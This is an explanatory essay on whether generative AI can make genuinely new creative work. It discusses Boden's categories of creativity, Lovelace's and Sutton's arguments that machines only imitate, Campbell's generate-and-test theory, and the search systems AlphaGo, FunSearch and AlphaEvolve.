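# Whether AI can produce genuinely new creative work, and what curiosity contributes to innovation

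## What it means for work to be new, creative or driven by curiosity

Generative AI is software that learns from very many examples to produce text, images, music or computer code resembling them. Scientists use it to look for proofs and hypotheses, and artists and writers use it to make pictures and stories. People disagree about whether it can make anything new in a strong sense or only rearranges what people have already made. They also disagree about the role of curiosity, the wish to find things out for their own sake. Some hold that curiosity is a cause of economic progress, and that machines would need it before they could take over innovation. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the words "new", "creative" and "curious" in different senses.

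### The standard definition, and surprise

Psychologists mostly define something as creative if it is original and effective, where "effective" may mean useful, fitting or valuable, depending on the field. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out this definition in 2012 in *The Standard Definition of Creativity*, which is still the most-cited article in the *Creativity Research Journal*, according to Kim and Runco in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*.

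The second condition, that creative work must have value, excludes nonsense. A random string of letters is very probably new, but nobody would call it creative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) cites Immanuel Kant as an early source of this idea because he remarked that there can be "original nonsense". Some philosophers reject the condition, arguing that a new method of torture may be ingenious but have no value. Berys Gaut replies that a creative thing need only be good of its kind. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to be good even for torture, and they think it could still be creative.

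Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist whose vocabulary much of the AI literature has adopted, added surprise as a third condition. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she describes a creative idea as new, valuable and surprising. *Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024) compares her conditions with the similar ones used by the United States Patent Office, which requires an invention to be new, useful and non-obvious.

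Value is probably the most disputed of the three conditions. In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), Boden argues that many disputes about creativity are really disputes about value, because values differ between cultures and change over time. Scientists can often say clearly what would make a result good, but artists mostly cannot. This is one reason to expect the argument about AI to go differently in mathematics than in painting.

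### New to its maker, or new in history

Boden gives the example of a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* but, like Shakespeare, compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden thinks it would be wrong to deny that the girl was creative, so she separates two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Every historically creative idea is also psychologically creative, but the reverse is not true. Isaac Newton's calculus was psychologically creative even if Gottfried Leibniz had already found it.

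The reason, according to the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner, is that Newton did not copy. On this view, the origin of the idea is what matters. Boden reasons similarly about the girl, whose remark would earn less credit if an adult had been talking around the subject with her and had mentioned one or two of the key ideas.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden also sorts creativity by how the new idea comes about. One kind, combinational creativity, puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as in Niels Bohr's picture of the atom as a small solar system or Shakespeare's image of sleep as a knitter. The combination needs some point, so joining ideas at random is not enough. Shakespeare's image has a point because sleep mends a worried mind as knitting can mend a torn sleeve.

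The other two kinds of creativity depend on what Boden calls a conceptual space, which is a style of thought and the rules that generate it, such as the rules of chess, the grammar of English, a theory of molecules or a way of composing music. Exploratory creativity finds new things that the rules already allow. Boden (1994), in *Creativity*, gives the scientific example of Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table, which had several empty places, and later chemists looked for the elements that belonged in them. Her artistic example is Mozart, who she thinks was great less for breaking musical rules than for how much he found within existing styles.

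Transformational creativity changes the rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Nineteenth-century chemists took organic molecules to be open strings of carbon atoms, and benzene did not fit. August Kekulé proposed that the string closes into a ring, which explained benzene and opened up the field of aromatic chemistry. In music, a tonal piece starts from a home key and must finish in it. Composers had moved further and further from the home key for generations before Arnold Schoenberg dropped the requirement and wrote atonal music.

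Boden counts exploration as real creativity alongside transformation, and points out that it is most of what even very original scientists and artists do. The border between the two is also blurred. The computer scientist Alan Bundy, in a comment published by the National Humanities Center, argued that transformation is just exploration at a higher level. Rugby players explore the rules of their game for new tactics, while the board that governs the sport explores possible changes to those rules, guided by safety and the spectators' enjoyment. Bundy thought that this explained a common complaint about creative programs, that a human programmer had usually done the hard part by laying out the possible rule changes beforehand.

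In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) answers a similar objection by distinguishing exploration, which keeps all the initial rules of the space, from transformation, which changes some of them. She concedes that any rule change, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or deep. Anyone who says that a machine has transformed a field, or that no machine ever could, is relying on such a judgement.

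### Judging the product, or the process and the maker

The definitions so far mostly concern the thing produced. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) distinguishes two standards for creativity. Under the functionalist standard, a judge considers only whether the output is new, valuable and surprising. Under the ontological standard, the judge also considers how the output came about, the social setting, and who or what made it. A beautiful seashell might meet the functionalist standard, but it fails the ontological one because no one designed it.

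Herbert Gelernter's geometry program shows how far apart the two standards can be. In the late 1950s it was given the task of proving that an isosceles triangle, one with two equal sides, has equal angles at its base. The usual proof draws a line from the apex A to the base BC and shows that the two halves match. The program instead compared the triangle ABC with the same triangle read in the other order, ACB. Side AB equals side AC, side AC equals side AB, and the angle at A is common to both, so the two triangles are congruent (identical in size and shape) and the angle at B equals the angle at C. *From Pappus to today* (Deakin, 2016), a history of this proof, opens with a passage whose writer finds the computer's version more elegant than the textbook's and wonders why none of the millions of children who learned the longer proof ever thought of the shorter one.

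The proof that Gelernter's program found was not new in history, because Pappus had found it in the fourth century. But nobody had put it into the program, and it was correct, short and unexpected, so someone judging the proof itself has good grounds for calling it creative in the psychological sense. Boden (1994), in *Precis of The creative mind*, refuses to call it creative. Pappus imagined lifting the triangle up and putting it back down in its own outline, which bends the rules by bringing a third dimension into a geometry of flat figures. The program stored the triangle as three letters, with no picture of it, and reached the proof by brute search. Two people who agreed about every step of the program could still disagree about whether the result was creative, and no further fact about the program would settle it, because one would be judging the proof and the other how the program reached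 it.

Franceschelli and Musolesi apply both standards to AI agents, meaning language models that can take actions with software tools. They find that agents partly meet the first standard. Their example is a formula in theoretical physics that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, derived by simplifying a set of expressions and spotting the pattern behind them. They think this falls short of transformation because it extends known examples in a direction those examples already suggest. They also admit that nobody has a good general test for transformation, and that it may be recognizable only when an agent does something like start a new artistic style or derive a new geometry.

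Franceschelli and Musolesi find that agents fall short of the second standard in three ways: they have no interest of their own in a task, they do not learn lastingly from what happens to them, and they have neither intentions nor a personality. Lasting learning is an engineering problem that many groups are working on. The lack of intentions and personality leads, as the two researchers say, to the question of whether machines are conscious, and no experiment on the outputs will settle that.

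A standard that judges creativity by process need not require consciousness or human-like intention. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (Zeng, 2026) requires neither, though it also denies that new output is sufficient. It sets ten requirements. Among other things, a creative machine must represent its surroundings, identify what is wrong or missing there, intervene, observe the consequences, and revise its view of the problem. The last requirement, that the machine live well alongside people, looks more like a condition for being a good creator than for being a creator at all. Its inclusion suggests how easily a process standard can gain extra requirements.

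### Curiosity, problem finding and curiosity-driven research

Psychologists use "curiosity" to mean wanting information for its own sake. A student who reads about volcanoes the night before an exam may not be curious about them, but one who keeps reading after the exam probably is. Intrinsic motivation is a broader term for doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable, and Franceschelli and Musolesi cite work by the psychologist Teresa Amabile that links it to more creative results. Computer scientists have built rough counterparts of curiosity into learning systems by rewarding them for encountering or learning something new.

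Problem finding means deciding which question is worth asking. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science places it at the start of the creative process, before anyone generates or evaluates ideas. Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld wrote that "the formulation of a problem is often more essential than its solution". The BACON programs, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed from the 1970s on, illustrate the difference. They recovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law of planetary motion from the data that the original scientists had used, but their designers had told them to look for mathematical relationships and to try the simplest first. Boden objects that the programs were "spoon-fed with the relevant questions". Galileo and others had first had to ask whether mathematics describes such events at all, which she considers the real breakthrough.

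Curiosity often leads people to find problems, but either can occur without the other. A factory manager who works out which machinery fault costs the most has found a problem, but may have been driven only by worry about money. A curious person may enjoy an evening reading answers that others found long ago, without finding a problem.

Curiosity-driven research is research that someone chooses for what it may explain, without a practical use in view. The term refers to how projects are chosen, not how researchers feel. A bored technician can run an experiment on the early universe, while a chemist developing paint for a company may be fascinated by the work. If research without a practical aim turns out to pay for itself many times over, that is a reason to fund it. But it does not yet show that the feeling of curiosity produced the returns, or that a machine without the feeling could not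 carry out the same projects.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. These pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model computes the probability of a text of T tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T as the product p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁), in which each factor is the probability of one token given all the earlier ones. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous body of text, including most of the web, and adjust its billions of internal numbers, called parameters, so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that came next. This stage rewards only a close match to existing text. To write, the model draws a token according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

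The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, which are scored, and training adjusts the parameters to favour answers that score well. The scores may reflect human raters' preferences or come from a verifier, which is anything that can check whether an answer is good, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. An answer can score well with a verifier even if nobody has ever written anything like it. Developers then often place the finished model inside an agent, a program that runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a calculation, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues until it gives a final answer. An agent can keep notes, but the model's parameters normally stay fixed throughout.

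Training a model this way complicates the older definitions. The girl in Boden's example deserves credit because she had never read *Macbeth*. A language model's training data almost certainly included the play and a great deal of commentary on it, so a striking phrase from the model is little evidence of creativity until someone checks how closely it resembles the training text. However, Boden judged in 2009 that combination was the hardest of her three kinds of creativity for computers, because no program had anything like an ordinary adult's store of associations. Pretraining now supplies a very large store of associations, and Franceschelli and Musolesi treat combination and exploration as things that agents can do.

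### Three positions

The first position is that generative models only imitate, so a system that learns from human work can rearrange that work but cannot get beyond it. Its defenders include Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. The second is that a system can arrive at new things by producing many variants and reliably keeping and building on the best of them, wherever the variants came from. The third is that machines lack curiosity and so will not find the questions that move a field forward, however well they answer the questions people give them. The first two positions contradict each other, and what the systems produce can count as evidence for one over the other. The third is compatible with the second, since a machine might solve every problem it is given and never come up with one of its own.

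## The case that generative models only imitate

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

People argued that computers can originate nothing long before anyone built one. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace translated an article about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed, and added her own *Notes by the Translator*. To discourage exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers, she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She thought it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, including work out the consequences of a formula, but could not anticipate a mathematical truth.

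Lovelace thought the Analytical Engine could produce results that nobody already had. An operator needed to know the sequence of operations, not the answer, and she expected this to make possible some calculations that were too long to do by hand. If someone could express the relations between musical notes in a suitable form, the engine "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music". An operator could even make up an arbitrary law for a series of numbers and get results that nobody would otherwise have thought of, though she considered this little more than an amusement. Her objection was that even when the output is new, the ideas in it come from whoever wrote the instructions.

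The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the classic reply in his paper on whether machines can think (Turing, 1950). He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the machines of her day and had not ruled out one that could learn. He then answered the stronger claim that a machine can "never do anything really new" by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from a seed that a teacher planted. Another stronger claim was that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing said that machines surprised him all the time, because he skimped on the calculations needed to predict what they would do. He thought people overlook this because they assume that anyone presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once.

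The reply about surprise is the weaker of the two, since a programming error is also surprising. The reply about teaching is better, because a standard that excludes everything traceable to what someone learned from others would exclude most human work too. But this only shows that the standard is too strict, and Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. He suggested that most minds resemble an atomic pile below critical size, since an idea that goes in produces on average less than one idea in reply. In a few minds, a single idea sets off a whole theory. Turing left open whether anyone could build a machine that does the same.

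Lovelace's objection, as she stated it, does not apply to language models, because nobody writes instructions for what a model should say. Developers write a training procedure, which sets the model's parameters. Someone who still thinks the ideas come from people has to argue that they come from the millions of people who wrote the training data.

### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, made this case in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a talk he recorded for a scientific workshop in June 2026. He begins with an old joke about a reviewer who calls a piece of research both novel and good, then adds that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He thinks this describes nearly all generative AI.

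He argues that when a generative model's output is good, it is because the people who made its training examples did good work. Output is new when it goes beyond those examples, which people call hallucination in answers to factual questions. The model goes beyond its examples by chance, since at each step it picks partly at random among several ways to continue. He concludes that any stretch of output is "either based on randomness or it's based on data", so it can be new or good but never both.

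Sutton argues that nobody can tell how original AI-generated stories and pictures are, even when they seem original, because the internet is too big for anyone to find the nearest source. He does not mean this as an insult, and says a mimic can be extremely useful if it is faster or cheaper than what it mimics. But science and mathematics need work that is both new and good.

Later in the talk, Sutton gives a different reason why generative models cannot discover anything. He says discovery takes variation, evaluation and selective retention, which means trying many things, seeing which work, and keeping those. A pretrained model produces plenty of variation, but it cannot evaluate what it has just produced. In his words, "the novelty flickers into existence", and it is lost if nobody recognizes its value. A person who asks for a batch of pictures and keeps the best one supplies the missing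 evaluation, and Sutton is willing to call the combined process discovery.

These two arguments are inconsistent. If a model never produces anything both new and good, the person looking through the pictures has no such picture to select. The argument about evaluation requires only that the model occasionally produce something new and good without being able to tell that it has, which is a weaker and more plausible claim than that it never does.

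Sutton exempts systems that have a clear objective for judging their attempts. He names AlphaGo, the Go program whose 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol startled professional players, and AlphaZero, which developed its own style of chess. His other examples include GT Sophy, which drives simulated racing cars better than any person, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaProof, which looks for mathematical proofs. He says each of these systems has found things that are novel and good.

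He also names Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. This is awkward because its central component is a language model. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* explains the exemption by noting that code either passes its tests or fails, so the agent can find out which of its attempts worked. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* treats the example as a real inconsistency and concludes that Sutton is right about a bare pretrained model but wrong about the larger systems that contain one. Sutton does grant that developers have augmented some language models into something more than generative AI, and says the limitation applies to the extent that a system relies on supervised learning, or learning from examples of the right output.

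Sutton had given deeper reasons a year earlier that do not depend on randomness. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), a podcast interview, Patel pressed him on why language models could not serve as a starting point for systems that learn from experience. Sutton replied that they mimic people, who have a model of the world, and that mimicking people is not the same as having such a model. A language model predicts what a person would say, whereas an animal learns by acting and seeing what happens. He also said that a language model has no goal, so nothing makes one answer better than another. When Patel pointed to gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton partly conceded the point. He said that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is computation, and that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, whereas in the physical world a system has to learn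 what its actions will do.

Sutton has a stake in the outcome. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported in July that Sutton had left the programmer John Carmack's company to build AI that learns in real time. But he was making much the same argument before he founded the new company, Oak Lab. He also gives the competition some credit, putting language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

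### Ten thousand sums

The claim that output comes either from the data or from chance is easy to test. There are 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, counting 37 + 58 and 58 + 37 separately. Suppose someone trains a small model on 9,000 of these sums and holds back the other 1,000.

A model trained in this way can correctly answer sums that were not in its training data, so it did not copy the answers. If the split is random, the training data will usually contain the same sum in the other order, so a careful tester would hold back both orders. Luck does not explain the result either. The most common answer, 99, is correct for 100 of the 10,000 sums, so always guessing 99 would get about 10 of the 1,000 unseen sums right. The tester can also remove chance by always taking the model's most probable answer, and the model can still get the unseen sums right.

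Sutton's either-or between copying and chance is false as it stands, because the model can also pick up the regularity that the examples share and apply it to new cases.

The example also bears on a more technical part of his talk, about backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, which works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Sutton describes the process as deterministic except for the parameters' small random starting values, so all the variation comes at the beginning. He thinks this is why networks gradually lose the ability to learn, and his group's remedy is to occasionally reset a little-used unit to new random values. That may well matter for a system that has to keep learning for years, but the random start is enough for learning to add.

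Another problem with the either-or is that chance and data can combine. Suppose a model writing a short story comes to ten points where the story could go on in three sensible ways. That makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible stories. The training data make each step sensible, chance determines which story appears, and nobody has written most of them. Many will be dull, since ten sensible steps don't guarantee a good story, but being new doesn't make them bad. Sutton himself says that useful variation is always partly informed and partly blind, as when a scientist chooses which theories to test, and this fairly describes how a language model writes.

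This example leaves much of the position intact. The sums were new to the model, but people have known how to add for thousands of years and could easily have calculated the missing answers. In Boden's terms, the model explored a space whose rules people had already worked out. Someone can accept the example and still argue that a model trained on human work will only ever find rules that humans found first.

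### Regularities that nobody had worked out

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg raised AlphaFold as a counterexample to Sutton's argument. The program predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Google DeepMind trained it mainly by supervised learning, on structures that laboratories had already measured. Nobody could have written down the rule connecting sequence to shape, yet AlphaFold learned from examples to make new and good predictions for proteins whose shapes nobody had measured.

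Pretraining compares each token a language model predicts with the real one, just as AlphaFold's training compared each predicted shape with the measured one. Sutton might say that this comparison gave AlphaFold a clear objective. But if comparison with known examples counts as evaluation, language models have always had it, and if it doesn't, AlphaFold should not be on his list.

A better defence is that AlphaFold learned from nature, while language models learn from people. Proteins follow physical laws whether or not anyone understands them, so their measured shapes can contain regularities that no human has noticed, whereas text contains what its writers thought. This fits what Sutton told Patel about mimicking people, although in the talk he groups models that produce "images like artists or nature" with those that mimic people.

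François Fleuret, another computer scientist, has also replied to this argument, saying that the people the models learn from had new ideas. If the data record people having new ideas, a good enough imitation of those people should have some too. A model can best predict the next line of a proof it has never seen if it has learned something about how mathematicians get from one line to the next, and that could carry over to a proof nobody has written. This is a good argument against the claim that an imitator could never produce anything new, but it does not show how often one will. Published work mostly contains the ideas that succeeded, without the months of failed attempts, so the training data include many discoveries but little of the process that led to them. Original steps are also rare by definition, and training to predict text favours whatever usually comes next.

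The most practically important objection is that developers stopped relying on imitation alone some time ago. Reinforcement learning now follows pretraining, and many models then work inside agents that can test what they write. Sutton's argument is strongest against a pretrained model working alone, which few people now use. Whether the later training adds new abilities or mostly brings out existing ones is a separate dispute, which depends on how search and reinforcement learning produce their results.

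### Leaving the dimensions of the examples

Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that language models can go beyond their examples, but claim that the models can do so only in certain directions. Their argument does not depend on randomness.

Franceschelli and Musolesi use the word "hyperpolation" for going beyond the examples into a dimension that the examples lack. For instance, if a row of weather stations along a flat coast all record the temperature at sea level, estimating the temperature at a village between two stations is interpolation, and estimating it at a village past the last station is extrapolation. Estimating the temperature a kilometre up would require hyperpolation, because height never varies in the data. Franceschelli and Musolesi think that transformational creativity requires hyperpolation, because to transform a field someone has to change or drop one of the dimensions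 that define it.

Some researchers argue that an AI agent cannot change how a field is understood because it chooses each action by predicting what text should come next, which keeps it within the understanding it learned from people. Its tools also reflect how people already think about the field. Some agents can write new tools, but the same language model writes them, so the tools fill gaps in the existing understanding instead of changing it. They also argue that models can derive conclusions from premises or generalize from cases, but cannot yet invent a law to explain what someone has observed.

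"Cannot" seems too strong here. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so nothing in its mathematical form rules out a text that founds a new geometry. The claim must be that such texts are too improbable ever to appear. Whether they are depends on the training, and Franceschelli and Musolesi themselves make an exception for models that further training has moved away from the human pattern.

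The dimensions of a language model's examples are also unclear. The training text includes accounts of Schoenberg giving up the home key, and of mathematicians who dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and got new geometries. A model could learn from these that people drop assumptions, and do the same in a field where nobody has. This is Bundy's point about rugby again, that a change of rules at one level can be an ordinary move at a higher one. One possible test is to train a system on examples with n dimensions and then question it about a space with n + 1. Franceschelli and Musolesi cite work of this kind, but note that designing such a test for a real field would itself take considerable transformational creativity.

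The weather map suggests a further doubt. A meteorologist who had only the sea-level readings, and no theory of the atmosphere, could not work out the temperature one kilometre up either. The limit comes from the data and applies to anyone who has nothing else. But the meteorologist can send up a balloon to measure the temperature there.

### Whether creativity needs a body

Some philosophers think that creativity depends on contact with the world, and that this contact requires a living body. Zappulli argues for this in *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity* (2026), drawing on the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese text that took shape in the centuries before 221 BCE. In one of its stories, a king gives Huizi an enormous gourd. Huizi tries to use it as a water container, but it is too heavy to lift. He splits it to make a ladle, but it is too big to scoop with, so he destroys it. His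 friend Zhuangzi asks why he did not make it into a vessel and float on the rivers and lakes.

On Zappulli's reading, Huizi was stuck once he had run through the uses for gourds that his culture had taught him. Zappulli thinks Boden's theory leaves people in much the same position, because it describes creativity as operations on ideas they already have. Language models do something similar with tokens, so the theory makes it easy to call them creative. He finds a different account in the *Zhuangzi*. The world has its own structure, but that structure does not determine how we should divide it up, just as an inkblot does not determine what we see in it. On this account, creativity means coming to see things differently. That begins in perception, and he argues that it requires a living body that acts in the world and tries out different ways of grasping it.

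I doubt that the story supports so much.

Huizi handled the gourd and cut it open, and Zhuangzi found the better use after hearing about it in conversation. Zhuangzi had presumably seen things float, and that experience may have helped him, but a description in words was enough to prompt the idea. The idea also looks like a combination, in Boden's sense, of a gourd and a boat.

Turing had considered a milder version of the objection, that his learning machine might have no legs or eyes. He answered that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, showed that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Keller had a body and a sense of touch, so her case does not refute Zappulli, but it does suggest that a mind can do without much of the usual perception. Zappulli also needs to explain why the body must be alive, since a robot with cameras and hands can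 act on things and register what happens. His argument is more persuasive for painting or biology than for mathematics, where someone can check a proof without looking at anything else.

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026), the sociologist Harry Collins makes a related case that does not depend on biology. He accepts that computers can make discoveries, including some beyond human endurance, in what he calls a closed space, such as a game with fixed rules or a set of clean data. He objects that BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted Kepler's laws, after astronomers had collected the observations and separated them from noise. Scientists at the frontier also have to agree on what counts as data, and Collins thinks they do this as members of a community that invents new language for problems nobody foresaw. An AI system that ran its own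 laboratory instruments would answer the objection about collecting data, even without a living body. To answer the rest, it would have to take part in the arguments by which scientists settle what their instruments have measured.

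## The case that generating and testing is enough

### Campbell's theory

Sutton's account of discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention closely matches a theory that the psychologist Donald Campbell set out in a 1960 paper on "blind variation and selective retention". Campbell called this process "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge", in a passage that Gary Cziko quotes in *Universal Selection Theory*. He reasoned that anyone who goes beyond what is known has to try ideas without yet knowing their worth, and that only a test can then separate the good ones from the bad.

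Critics objected that scientists do not guess blindly. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three meanings of "blind". Variation is random if all variants are equally likely. It is undirected if a variant's usefulness does not affect its chance of appearing, as biologists believe of genetic mutations. It is unjustified if nobody knows in advance that the variant will work. A chemist trying to explain a reaction thinks of chemical explanations, so the guesses are neither random nor undirected, but they are still unjustified. Campbell later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified". Kronfeldner concludes that the two sides agree on the facts but disagree about whether a term from biology fits them.

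Language models guess much as the chemist does. *The Principle of Blind Variation* defends Campbell by arguing that today's informed guesses come from the remembered successes of earlier trial and error. People did most of the trial and error behind a language model's guesses, so they keep some of the credit for what it proposes.

Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, turns the theory into a formula. Each idea gets three numbers between 0 and 1: p is the probability that it comes to mind at the outset, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how well the person already knew its usefulness. Its creativity is then

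c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v).

Someone who solves a quadratic equation with the textbook formula knows the answer will be right, so v is 1 and c is 0. An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41. This definition requires creativity to involve some blindness, so the theory can look like a tautology, as Simonton concedes. Whether generating and testing can produce discoveries in practice is still an open question. Computer programs are a good way to investigate it, because their builders can list what went into them.

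### Partial credit

Some tests guide a search much better than others. Cziko imagines a thief with a stolen bank card who doesn't know its four-digit code. There are 10,000 possible codes, and each failure rules out only one. If the cash machine showed which digits were right, the thief could enter 0000, 1111, 2222 and so on, and would have the full code within ten attempts. Keeping partial successes and building on them is called cumulative selection, and it works only if the test shows when an attempt is partly right.

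Partial credit can also mislead. In another of Cziko's examples, a low dose of a drug lowers blood pressure somewhat, a medium dose hardly works, and a high dose works best. A doctor who starts low and accepts only small changes that improve the result will never reach the high dose. The usual remedy is to start from many points and keep a varied population of candidates.

### AlphaGo and move 37

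Google DeepMind's AlphaGo shows how a search can go beyond the human play it learned from. A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can check every continuation. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015.

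AlphaGo used three main neural networks. The first learned from 30 million positions in human games and predicted the human's next move correctly 57% of the time. The second started as a copy of the first and trained by playing earlier versions of itself, which made it more likely to choose moves that led to wins. After this training, it beat the first network in more than 80% of their games. The third learned to predict the winner from a position, using 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

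To choose a move, AlphaGo explored possible continuations. At each position it followed the move with the highest Q plus a bonus. Q was the average result of that move so far, and the bonus was proportional to P / (1 + N), where P was the first network's probability for the move and N was how many times the search had already tried it. When it reached a new position, it averaged the third network's prediction with the result of a quick simulated game, and used that average to update Q for every move leading there. After many rounds it played the move it had tried most often.

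AlphaGo played move 37 in the second game of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the South Korean champion, and commentators at first took it for a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. That figure comes from the network trained on human games, so it is an estimate of how likely a human was to play there.

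The bonus formula shows how the search could come to try such a move. Suppose a popular move has P = 0.5 and the unusual one has P = 0.0001. At first the popular move's bonus is 5,000 times larger. After 4,999 tries it has shrunk to 0.5 / 5,000, or 0.0001, the same as the bonus of the untried move. If the popular move's results are no better by then, the search turns to the unusual one and keeps exploring it if the results are good. AlphaGo therefore looked first at the moves humans tend to play, but chose its move based on the results.

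Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but after the move he said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Simonton's formula supports him. With p at 0.0001 and v near 0 before the search, c is almost equal to u, which was high because the move was very useful. Lee's own 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him win it, also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. But the formula has no term for understanding or intention, so it would not persuade someone who judges creativity by the process, as Boden did with the geometry program.

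A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play with no human games and became stronger still. In Go, at least, search could succeed without the shortcut of human examples.

### FunSearch

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, combined a language model with a program that scored the model's output. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied it to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). A cap set is a collection of points, no three in a line, on a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and lines may wrap around the edges. The problem is to find the largest one. In two dimensions, the grid has nine points and the largest cap set has four. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points (3⁸), and mathematicians know the exact answer only up to six dimensions.

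The researchers supplied a scoring program and the skeleton of a solution. The skeleton started with no points and repeatedly added the highest-priority point that did not complete a line. The model only had to write the function that assigned the priorities, starting from a trivial version that treated all points alike.

In each round, FunSearch picked two earlier functions, favouring short ones with high scores, and labelled the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1. It then asked the model to write the next version. FunSearch ran the new function and discarded it if it failed, took too long or produced an invalid set. Otherwise, it scored and stored the function. To keep the candidates varied, FunSearch developed several separate populations, called islands. From time to time, it wiped out the worse half of the islands and restarted each with a copy of one of the best functions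 from the surviving islands.

After about a million samples, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any found before. The model cannot have copied the set, because no one had found one that large, so this is better evidence of novelty than a striking phrase or picture. FunSearch produced the set as a short, readable program, which the researchers simplified to work out how the set was built.

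The researchers also used FunSearch to study how the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions, n. The nth root of its size approaches a constant that mathematicians knew to be between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in the winning program and used it to search for larger constructions. The work as a whole gave the biggest improvement to the lower bound in 20 years.

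The researchers never retrained the model for the problem. The model wrote code, much of which presumably scored badly, and the evaluator and database built the occasional improvements into a discovery. In Boden's terms this was exploration, because nobody changed the rules of the problem. People had chosen the problem, written the test and set the form of the answer.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

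In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) extended the method to much larger programs, with code spread across several files. The user writes instructions and supplies a starting program and an evaluator. Language models propose changes to the code, and the system compiles and scores the results. Only correct, high-ranking programs go back into the database. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the method to code that computes on encrypted data. It explains that the database balances scores against differences in properties such as program length, so an unusual program can survive for later rounds even if it is not the best overall.

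AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers). The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method can be applied twice to a 4 × 4 matrix by treating it as a 2 × 2 matrix of smaller blocks, which takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement for this case in 56 years.

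AlphaEvolve developed a search algorithm that found the 48 multiplications, rather than writing them down directly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that running a language model takes a lot of computing power, but once the model has written a good search strategy, ordinary computers can carry out the search with much less. Generating and testing then happen at two levels, since AlphaEvolve tries out search strategies and each strategy tries out answers.

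Researchers soon built on AlphaEvolve. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, used it to find structures that strengthen proofs of how hard certain optimization problems are to solve, even approximately. *CodeEvolve* (2025) provided an open-source version that works with freely available language models. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (May 2026) applied the approach to filling a table with as many ones as possible without creating a forbidden pattern. The paper contrasts AlphaEvolve, which leaves the language model unchanged, with TTT-Discover, which adapts the model's parameters to each problem.

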